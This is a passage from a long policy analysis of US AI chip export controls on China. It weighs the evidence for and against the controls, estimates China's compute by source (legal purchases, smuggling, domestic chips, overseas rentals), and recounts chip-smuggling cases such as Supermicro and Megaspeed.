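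*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, which is hard to explain if Chinese developers are desperate for compute. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Feith adds that some officials may want to force developers to use Huawei, and that some developers may already get better chips by smuggling or renting. Beijing may therefore be accepting a shortage now to build a stronger industry later. But the longer it refuses the H200, the harder it is to believe that the shortage is as severe as supporters of the controls think.

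### Smuggling as a cost

Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Supporters of the controls regard this as a serious leak that still leaves China at a disadvantage. Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, argues that the controls remain effective because they impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI development. A company that buys through brokers pays more, waits longer, and cannot easily plan a large data centre around uncertain deliveries.

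Feith goes further and treats the smuggling as a sign of success, arguing that nobody would smuggle chips they could easily replace. The smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want Nvidia's chips, but it is weak evidence that the controls work, because supporters could credit a low level of smuggling to good enforcement and a high level to the pain the controls cause. Prices and quantities are a better test. This step of the argument would fail if restricted chips sold in China for about the American price and arrived as quickly, or if Chinese developers assembled smuggled chips into clusters as large as the biggest American ones.

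Smuggled and rented chips also narrow the gap. McGuire's percentages cover only what Huawei and Nvidia produce. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares all the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, and puts the American lead at about sixfold before any tightening. China is still well behind on that measure, but by much less than in chip production.

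The Asia Society essay cites signs of a chip shortage in Chinese AI services. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at a fifth of their earlier level after demand overwhelmed its servers. One would expect such limits if the controls worked, but they are weak evidence because American developers have also had trouble getting enough chips.

### The stricter version: nobody has applied the controls fully

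Many supporters add that the controls achieved about as much as Washington allowed. They argue that China got most of its advanced compute and chipmaking machines because rules came late, licences were generous and enforcement was weak. McGuire says the tool controls are "working—but not well enough".

The best evidence concerns chipmaking tools. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, uses sales data that the committee obtained from the five leading toolmakers. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with these companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, when the broad controls began. Much of this equipment was legal to sell, and some of it went to factories that make older chips. But companies under American restrictions were among the toolmakers' top customers, and BIS had licensed sales to SMIC after putting it on the Entity List.

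Allied companies also made some of the sales that American companies lost. In *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), Dean Ball calls this the worst of both worlds for the United States. Ball had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for closing such gaps. According to McGuire, allied engineers still maintain machines at SMIC and Huawei sites, but American engineers have had to stop.

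Listing companies one at a time gave buyers time to adapt. The House Select Committee on China found that Lam Research may have moved some sales from listed Chinese factories to newer substitutes that BIS had not yet listed. Foundry rules also came late. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to BIS in August 2026 that Huawei had used a front company, Sophgo, to get millions of logic dies from TSMC.

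City Journal reports that the hardware seized in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than BIS's entire annual enforcement budget. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in November 2026, after the story became public. Licensing policy worked against the controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) criticises the department for tightening some rules while approving better chips in return for a share of the revenue.

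Supporters of almost any disappointing policy can say that it was never properly applied. Some of these gaps were also deliberate. China accounted for 39 percent of the toolmakers' revenue in 2024, so a complete ban would have been expensive for them and for allied governments. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule because China could cut off rare earths. A stricter policy might have brought more retaliation or lost the allies' cooperation, so its supporters cannot assume that it would have achieved everything they expect.

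### What tighter rules should do

The stricter version does make a prediction that others can check: when Washington closes a gap, China's supply should visibly fall.

The evidence from tool sales is thin so far. McGuire notes that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after the December 2024 rules. But three months is a short period, and Chinese companies had stockpiled machines beforehand. Some purchases may also have moved to unlisted factories, so a fall in China's total purchases would be more convincing. McGuire also makes a bolder prediction that a ban on allied servicing would probably degrade China's existing 7nm production. He would be wrong if allied engineers left and SMIC kept up its output for several years.

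The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a clearer test because there is a baseline. Kok and colleagues report that, before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that the compute Chinese firms could use in overseas data centres would grow from about one million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule works, the actual figure should be far lower. Rhodium Group estimates that strictly enforcing controls on rentals and smuggling, and ending H200 licences, would raise American compute in 2027 from six times China's to twelve times.

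The first reactions suggest that the controls are holding China back. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

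These warnings and pauses come from the first few weeks, and nobody has yet measured a fall in supply. The grace period for existing customers is still running, and suppliers may resume deliveries once their lawyers work out what the rule permits. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If Chinese firms' total compute grows through 2027 about as fast as analysts expected before the rule, the stricter version will have failed its best test so far.

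A success in 2027 might not last. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who expect tighter controls to partly constrain access to compute, while demand for cheap AI services could speed the move to domestic chips. Rhodium Group finds that even under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 could range from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mainly on how quickly Chinese factories increase production.

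## The case that the controls have leaked and strengthened China's industry

Critics think the controls have cost American companies a huge market without keeping China from advanced AI. The best-known critic, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, as Arab News reported in *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

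*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the controls rest on an outdated idea of how AI improves. Imran Khalid, a columnist at Foreign Policy in Focus (FPIF), thinks restricting a technology encourages the other side to build it. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), shares much of this view, but considers it sensible in principle to keep the best chips from China.

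Nvidia has a financial interest in the controls, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Mueller replies in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that some large American companies lobby for the controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors.

Critics of the controls tend to conflate three claims: that restricted chips reach Chinese users anyway (leakage), that the controls strengthen China's own chip industry (backfire), and that Chinese developers can build good enough models with less compute (irrelevance). Each could be true while the other two are false.

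### Leakage

CSIS points out that factories make chips by the million and that smugglers can easily hide them or ship them inside other equipment. In one case, three men allegedly deceived Dell and Supermicro into selling them $390 million worth of servers with banned Nvidia chips, which then went to Malaysia. CSIS notes that such cases came to light by chance and infers that the real traffic is larger. That is plausible, but the cases don't show how much larger. Nanos and colleagues use trade statistics and their own data to argue that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

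Chatham House says that fast-growing demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce. It adds that smuggling appears to be growing and that many people seem willing to break the rules for profit. It compares the trade to that in spyware, which brokers and resellers reportedly helped expand despite export bans. Mueller argues that Washington can stop the leaks only by extending the controls to more and more of the digital economy. The rules have broadly followed that pattern since 2022, spreading from shipments to China to the tenants of foreign data centres.

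Critics also cite the American controls on encryption. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, describes how encryption methods spread through academic publications and free software, and how Washington had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. But anyone can copy software at almost no cost, while every smuggled chip has to be made in a factory, so the comparison is more relevant to controls on AI models than to controls on chips.

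The leakage claim in its historical form is that Chinese firms got a large amount of compute despite the controls. A careful count that found few restricted chips in China, and little renting abroad, would refute it. A stronger claim is that no government could stop the leakage at a reasonable cost. That would be wrong if enforcement cut the flow sharply and kept it low for several years. Sanders argues in The Cipher Brief that chips that verify their own location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels if Washington had the political will.

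### Backfire

Before the controls, a Chinese chip designer had to persuade customers to give up a better Nvidia chip and the software they already knew. The controls removed much of that competition. Customers with no alternative buy the domestic chip, adapt their programs to it and find its faults, and their money pays for the next generation. According to CSIS, Beijing used to spend mainly on manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available, but it now also puts massive resources into chip research.

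Huang worries most about software. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, released a model on Huawei's chips first. If such models ran best on Huawei hardware, developers in other countries would have a reason to buy that hardware too. Huang warned two House committees on 1 December 2026 that the restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build its scale and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he compared this to American mistakes over 5G mobile networks.

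The backfire argument also holds that the controls hurt American companies. Khalid argues that lost Chinese sales would have paid for research, while Beijing can cover its own companies' losses. CSIS adds that Western toolmakers with less business in China are reportedly less able to follow Chinese firms' work. So far, the evidence that research has suffered is weak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a separate 2024 CSIS study that found no negative effect on innovation at thirty firms. Nvidia is also unlikely to be short of research money, given demand from the rest of the world.

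Huawei's leaders say American pressure helped the company. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ren, the company's founder, asked The New York Times to pass on his thanks to President Trump. Executives call a gilded hallway at Huawei's headquarters the Trump Corridor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry* quotes the rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, as saying that Huawei would not have developed its new chip architecture without that pressure.

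In November 2026, by contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). This account and Huawei's can both be true, because the controls could hurt now and help later. But neither is strong evidence, since Huawei wants customers to believe in its chips and the ministry wants the controls lifted. Ren was more modest in June 2025, telling Chinese state media that the United States overstated Huawei's achievements, China Daily reported. Stan cites an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

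The hardest question for this claim is what China would have done without the controls. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that Chinese state support for chips will total well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030. That support began five years before Washington listed Huawei. Ma (2026) says in the state-run Global Times article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that American restrictions added urgency, but an economist Ma interviewed credits the progress to years of research, industrial funds and government support.

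Beijing has also protected Chinese chipmakers itself. Mueller notes that it discourages companies from buying Nvidia chips and launched a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024, and he concludes that the controls help Beijing get the self-sufficiency it wants. He may be right, but Beijing's push for self-sufficiency also means that lifting the controls might not win back Nvidia's Chinese customers. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling as many H200s as its American licences allowed, and that H200 shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

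A ban on Nvidia's chips removes Huawei's main competitor, while bans on foundry services, memory and tools take away what Huawei needs to make its own. The claim that the controls backfired is therefore most plausible for the chip bans. For the policy as a whole to have backfired, the gain in customers and funding must outweigh the loss of supplies. The claim would be wrong if Chinese investment and domestic sales grew no faster than they would have under earlier plans, or if Huawei's output stayed small for years because it could not get enough dies and memory. Huawei now plans to have its Ascend 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Ma. Large deliveries at that time would be evidence that the controls backfired.

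### Irrelevance

Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but doubts that this matters as much as Washington thinks, because developers can also improve models with better algorithms and designs, and with cheaper ways of running them. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model priced well below its American rivals. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data (training material generated by other models).

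DeepSeek is a poor test of the claim, however. The Cipher Brief notes that DeepSeek used H800s, which had the H100's full arithmetic speed and were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its success shows how much a skilled team could do with slower links between chips, but is much weaker evidence of what that team could do with far less compute. American developers can also copy efficient methods, especially published ones, and apply them with more compute.

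According to Sanders, reaching a given level of capability takes less compute every year, while advancing the frontier takes more. Efficiency gains therefore undermine absolute denial, but not necessarily relative denial. Martijn Rasser, another analyst in The Cipher Brief, argues that developers at the frontier need both efficiency and raw compute.

Some critics reply that wide adoption matters as well as frontier capability. Chatham House argues that the AI race is now about using models and benefiting from them as well as building the best one first, and that smaller models gain value as more people adopt them. Khalid makes a similar argument about Chinese firms that sell specialised systems for logistics, health care and manufacturing in Southeast Asia. This is a reasonable view of economic competition, but it does little to address a government's worries about what the most capable models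 can do. Running models for many users also takes a lot of compute, even if each model is small.

Huawei argues more narrowly that China can do without the best chips. Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) reports that the company links many weaker processors to get similar computing power. This approach still needs large amounts of compute, so it depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

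In its own proposals, Chatham House also assumes that compute matters. It would add compute thresholds, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limits on what users can ask those systems to do. The first two would achieve little if developers could do without large amounts of compute.

The irrelevance claim would be wrong if Chinese models fell further behind as the compute gap widened, or if Chinese developers with good engineers repeatedly delayed or shrank their models for lack of chips. The claim would gain support if Chinese models kept pace for several years on much less compute without depending on copying the outputs of American models.

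### How the claims fit together

The critics hold different combinations of these claims:

| Holder | Leakage | Backfire | Irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Long denied it | Main argument | Sometimes |
| Chatham House | Yes | Hardly discussed | Main argument |
| Khalid (FPIF) | Not discussed | Main argument | In part |
| CSIS's *Limits* paper | Yes | Main argument | In part |
| Huawei's executives | Not their argument | Yes | Only for the best chips |

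Nvidia's position shows that the controls could have strengthened China's industry even if they hadn't leaked. For years Huang said he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China, as CBS News recalls in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). He could also say, without contradicting himself, that the controls had backfired, because a ban with no leaks gives domestic suppliers the most protection.

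Leakage limits the backfire, because a developer that can easily get smuggled or rented Nvidia chips has less reason to buy from Huawei and rewrite its software. If leakage is large, the controls have protected Huawei less than the backfire argument assumes. Better enforcement would reduce the leakage but give Chinese firms a stronger reason to replace the missing chips.

Leaky controls and a stronger Chinese chip industry can coexist in some circumstances. If demand is so high that Huawei sells every chip it can make, it loses few sales to smuggled chips, though they may still keep the best developers on Nvidia's software. State-owned companies may have to buy domestic chips while private ones use brokers. An unreliable supply also encourages buyers to look for a substitute, even when they can get most of what they want. Some leaks help Huawei directly. Smuggled accelerators compete with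 Huawei's, but the dies it got from TSMC through a front company went into its own products.

Huang has combined the claims less carefully. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, criticizes him for claiming both that Nvidia's chips are far better than China's and that China can already make all the chips it needs. In May 2025 Huang also said that the controls had cost Nvidia a lot of revenue "and nothing changed", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the controls sped up Chinese firms. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say China was "nanoseconds behind", as FDD points out.

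### Where critics and supporters agree

Most of these critics accept that the controls had some effect. Khalid says they raised prices and delayed China's access to the most advanced nodes by several years, and CSIS says they briefly set back China's chip industry. The critics therefore disagree with McGuire and other supporters mostly about how large the effect is and how long it will last. Even Huang accepted the need to fight smuggling and have strong licensing rules, according to the House Select Committee on China's summary of his testimony, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

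CSIS agrees with McGuire that restrictions on chipmaking tools can work because the machines are so hard to move and maintain. That makes the tools hard to smuggle, but a ban can still backfire if Chinese engineers learn to build the machines themselves. Khalid thinks this has begun, and cites a February 2026 analysis that found China's toolmakers far more mature than seemed plausible a few years earlier.

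## How much compute China has and where it came from

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled, made or rented chips totalling about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). This is the fullest public estimate of China's compute.

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
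| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

### How firm each line is

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The H20 accounts for about half of the compute China bought legally. The 116,000 H800s that Nvidia sold in the year before October 2023 added more than half as much compute as the 1.5 million H20s sold later. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide and ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share.

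For Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk relied on Epoch AI's data and company reports. Huawei supplied 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came next with 70,500, and eight smaller designers made up the rest. Some of their sales figures stop in June 2025, so the 904,000 figure may be a little low.

The smuggling line combines a think tank's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 with ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100e. The 2025 figure was 240,000 until American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers, which led ChinaTalk to raise it by 30 percent.

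Rented compute is the largest item in the estimate and has the weakest evidence behind it. ChinaTalk estimated the size of the overseas clusters it knew about, then applied a multiplier to account for the others. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is roughly all the compute that cloud companies could have rented out after serving the American frontier laboratories, and King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. That is about 37,500 H100e, so it would take 27 such deals to reach ChinaTalk's total.

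ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This is probably wrong, because the heavy data traffic during training is between chips in the same building. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

The total's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes almost exactly from adding up the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors in the four lines are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the real 90 percent range would be narrower.

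### A second estimate, from demand

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what Chinese AI services do, without seeing the first result, and also reached 2.8 million H100e. The calculation has four steps:

1. Running models for chatbots, businesses, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously.
2. Chips in service are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
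3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, a figure scaled up from what DeepSeek disclosed about one model. If training chips run for four months a year at 80 percent use, that needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. These add up to about 558,000 H100e. Assuming that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are in use, the whole stock is 2.8 million.

The agreement is much less reassuring than it looks, because the last step multiplies the result by five based on a guess. ChinaTalk considers 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million, so nearly any figure in the supply-side range would have matched.

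The method also seems to adjust for idle chips twice. Averaged over a year, training uses about 34,000 H100e, which brings the total average load to 271,000. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of chips doing any work at a given moment. Dividing the average load by that share gives a stock of about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

The figure for rented chips is also hard to reconcile with the demand-side estimate. A million rented H100e at 55 percent use would do twice as much work as that estimate includes for all of Chinese AI, and companies have little reason to rent chips and leave them idle. Chinese firms may rent less than ChinaTalk estimates, or they may run much more AI than it could find. Some of the rented capacity may also have been reserved but not yet running.

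### China's share of the world's compute

The big American designers and Huawei had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. China's share depends on whether the rented chips count:

- With rented chips, China had 2.84 million of the 20 million, or about 14 percent.
- Without them, it had 1.82 million, or about 9 percent.

The higher share better measures what Chinese developers could use at the time, while the lower one is closer to what they would keep if other governments cut off the rentals.

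Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Without those, ChinaTalk's total is 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 percent, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records instead and finds that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. Neither method counts a B200 that ByteDance rents in Malaysia as China's, because it is counted under the cloud company in the ownership data and under Malaysia in the customs data.

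Spending points to a gap of similar size. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much as Chinese companies in data centres in 2025.

The Chinese government's own figure is harder to compare. According to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the National Data Administration counted 1.59 million PFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, but the report doesn't give the length of the numbers in each operation. An H100 reaches 1.98 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit ones, so the official total equals about 800,000 H100e if officials counted 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones.

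The 16-bit reading is close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk places inside China, but this may be a coincidence. Officials probably include older chips that ChinaTalk ignores, and operators have good reason not to report smuggled ones. Chinese agencies also publish different totals. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the industry ministry's figure for June 2026, 2,185 EFLOPS (thousands of PFLOPS). *全国500座智算中心* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites 2,450 EFLOPS from the National Data Administration for the same month. The second figure may be higher because that agency includes more kinds of computing.

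### How Chinese the Chinese-made chips are

Huawei's Ascend 910C accounts for more than half of the compute from Chinese-designed chips, 499,000 of 904,000 H100 equivalents. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory. Epoch AI says Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025.

Without the 910C, Chinese designers supplied about 405,000 H100e, or 14 percent of China's total. That is roughly the most that could have been made entirely in Chinese factories, which themselves use imported machines. The real figure is probably lower, since other Chinese chips may also contain foreign parts. Much of the compute counted as "domestic" therefore depended on gaps in the controls on foundries and memory, and China could not have supplied that much again once its stocks of foreign parts ran out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026,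 when about a third of its new accelerators will still contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

### Idle data centres

Some of this compute gets little use. Huxiu reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in mid-2026 and that over half were empty, but Alibaba's chief executive said almost none of his company's cloud chips were idle.

Estimates of how much China uses its computing capacity vary widely. Tencent Cloud manager Zhang Jin puts average GPU use in the country's AI data centres below 30 percent. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) explains that Zhang multiplies 0.5, for how fully the chips are loaded, by 0.6, for how efficiently they run. The same article says leading platforms reach 90 to 95 percent. The industry ministry reported that the country's computing facilities were 71.4 percent used in June 2026.

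These figures can differ so much because they measure different things. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five meanings of utilisation in the Chinese industry: the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of equipment switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of a training run is useful calculation, and how much of the compute earns money. In one centre in western China, less than half of the racks were full and the servers in them were less than 30 percent used, so the centre delivered under 15 percent of what its planners intended. The article also rejects the widely repeated claim that 80 percent of Chinese data centres are idle, because that figure counts ordinary data centres together with AI ones.

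The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that users used 37 percent of the card-hours available in 2025, or 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion. About 430,000 cards running all year would provide 3.8 billion hours, but ChinaTalk counts some 4.4 million cards that Chinese firms bought legally or made. Even though many of those arrived during the year, the institute must have left out most of the country's cards, probably including many in the big technology companies' own data centres.

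Local governments caused part of the problem by judging projects on investment, racks and nominal computing power. Many also planned for training large models when most customers only wanted to run or adapt existing ones. Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that poor software compatibility and scheduling also leave weaker chips idle while demand for advanced ones exceeds supply. Developers have long preferred foreign hardware. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips.

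This evidence doesn't justify cutting China's 1.8 million H100e to 30 percent, because American chips also run well below their rated speed and the idle Chinese chips tend to be weaker ones, which count for less in H100e. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls it a lazy assumption that China's data centres are empty, and counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. China has more than 40 percent of America's data-centre power but, according to Epoch AI's customs figures, only about 14 percent of its AI compute. These data centres also do ordinary computing, but the difference suggests that China is much shorter of good chips than of buildings or electricity.

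### Updating the count to the end of 2026

Later evidence substantially changes two lines. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published later in April, estimated that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. Epoch AI calls this roughly a third of China's compute, but that share excludes rentals and is closer to a fifth when they are included.

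Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100e in 2026, almost as much as the total ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese designers up to then. Legal imports hardly grew. An American official told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company must keep most of the H200s it may buy outside the mainland.

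World supply grew much faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, and its sales data show about 3 million more from Google's chips in the second and third quarters. Adding Huawei's 880,000 and the earlier 20 million brings the total to about 47 million, excluding any 2026 sales by other designers.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 480,000 |
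| Smuggled | 660,000 | 660,000 |
| Made by Chinese designers | 904,000 | 1,780,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 1,026,000 |
| China's total | 3.1 million | 4.0 million |
| World total | 20 million | 47 million |
| China's share with rentals | 15% | 8% |
| China's share without rentals | 10% | 6% |

The second column is a cautious estimate that uses ChinaTalk's April count as the total for the end of 2025. It includes no smuggling in 2026, no new rentals and no new chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors. If smugglers brought in as much compute in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, about 480,000 H100e, and those competitors sold as much in 2026 as in all earlier years combined, China would have about 4.6 million H100e. Its compute would have grown by half during the year, but its share would still have fallen by a third, to about 10 percent.

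China's share may have fallen less than the table shows. Epoch AI's customs data put the share at about 10 percent in October 2026 without rentals, compared with 6 percent in the table, so the table's sum may miss some chips that entered the country during the year.

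## How restricted chips reached Chinese users anyway

More than half of the compute available to Chinese firms at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips or chips the firms rented abroad. Huawei also got logic dies for its own chips from TSMC through another company. Smuggling broke US law throughout, but renting was generally legal until November 2026, so better enforcement alone would have stopped very little of the renting.

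### Servers that went on to China

Nvidia's chips often change hands several times before anyone switches them on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), describes a chain from Nvidia through server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, or through a few large distributors, to many small resellers around the world. A seller is liable for a later diversion only if it knew that the buyer planned one. The seller must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them, but a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia with convincing papers can still pass its checks.

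The largest known case involves servers from Supermicro, a California company. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a firm figure for the shipments to China only for about three weeks in the spring of 2025, when they totaled at least $510 million.

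Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had left for China and the conspirators had filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working copies in Supermicro boxes. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same copies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to loosen and reattach serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

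Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

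Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is suspected of sending Nvidia GPUs to China because its recorded imports exceed the number Nvidia found at its sites. According to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia cited by Thairath Online, a Thai news site, the company imported about 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage, in transit or with another buyer in the region.

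American officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. They inspected it with Singapore's police in June 2025, the month Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list, according to a joint statement of 16 November 2026 from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The departments confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Nobody has yet proved in court that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

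Investigators have also documented many smaller cases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or half a percent of the value of what the buyer in the Supermicro case ordered. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, which little-known suppliers had bundled into larger contracts.

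### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One estimates how many chips disappeared from legal trade outside China, and the other estimates how many were sold by brokers inside the country. Smuggled chips have to pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree. Both calculations use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to see how widely the totals vary.

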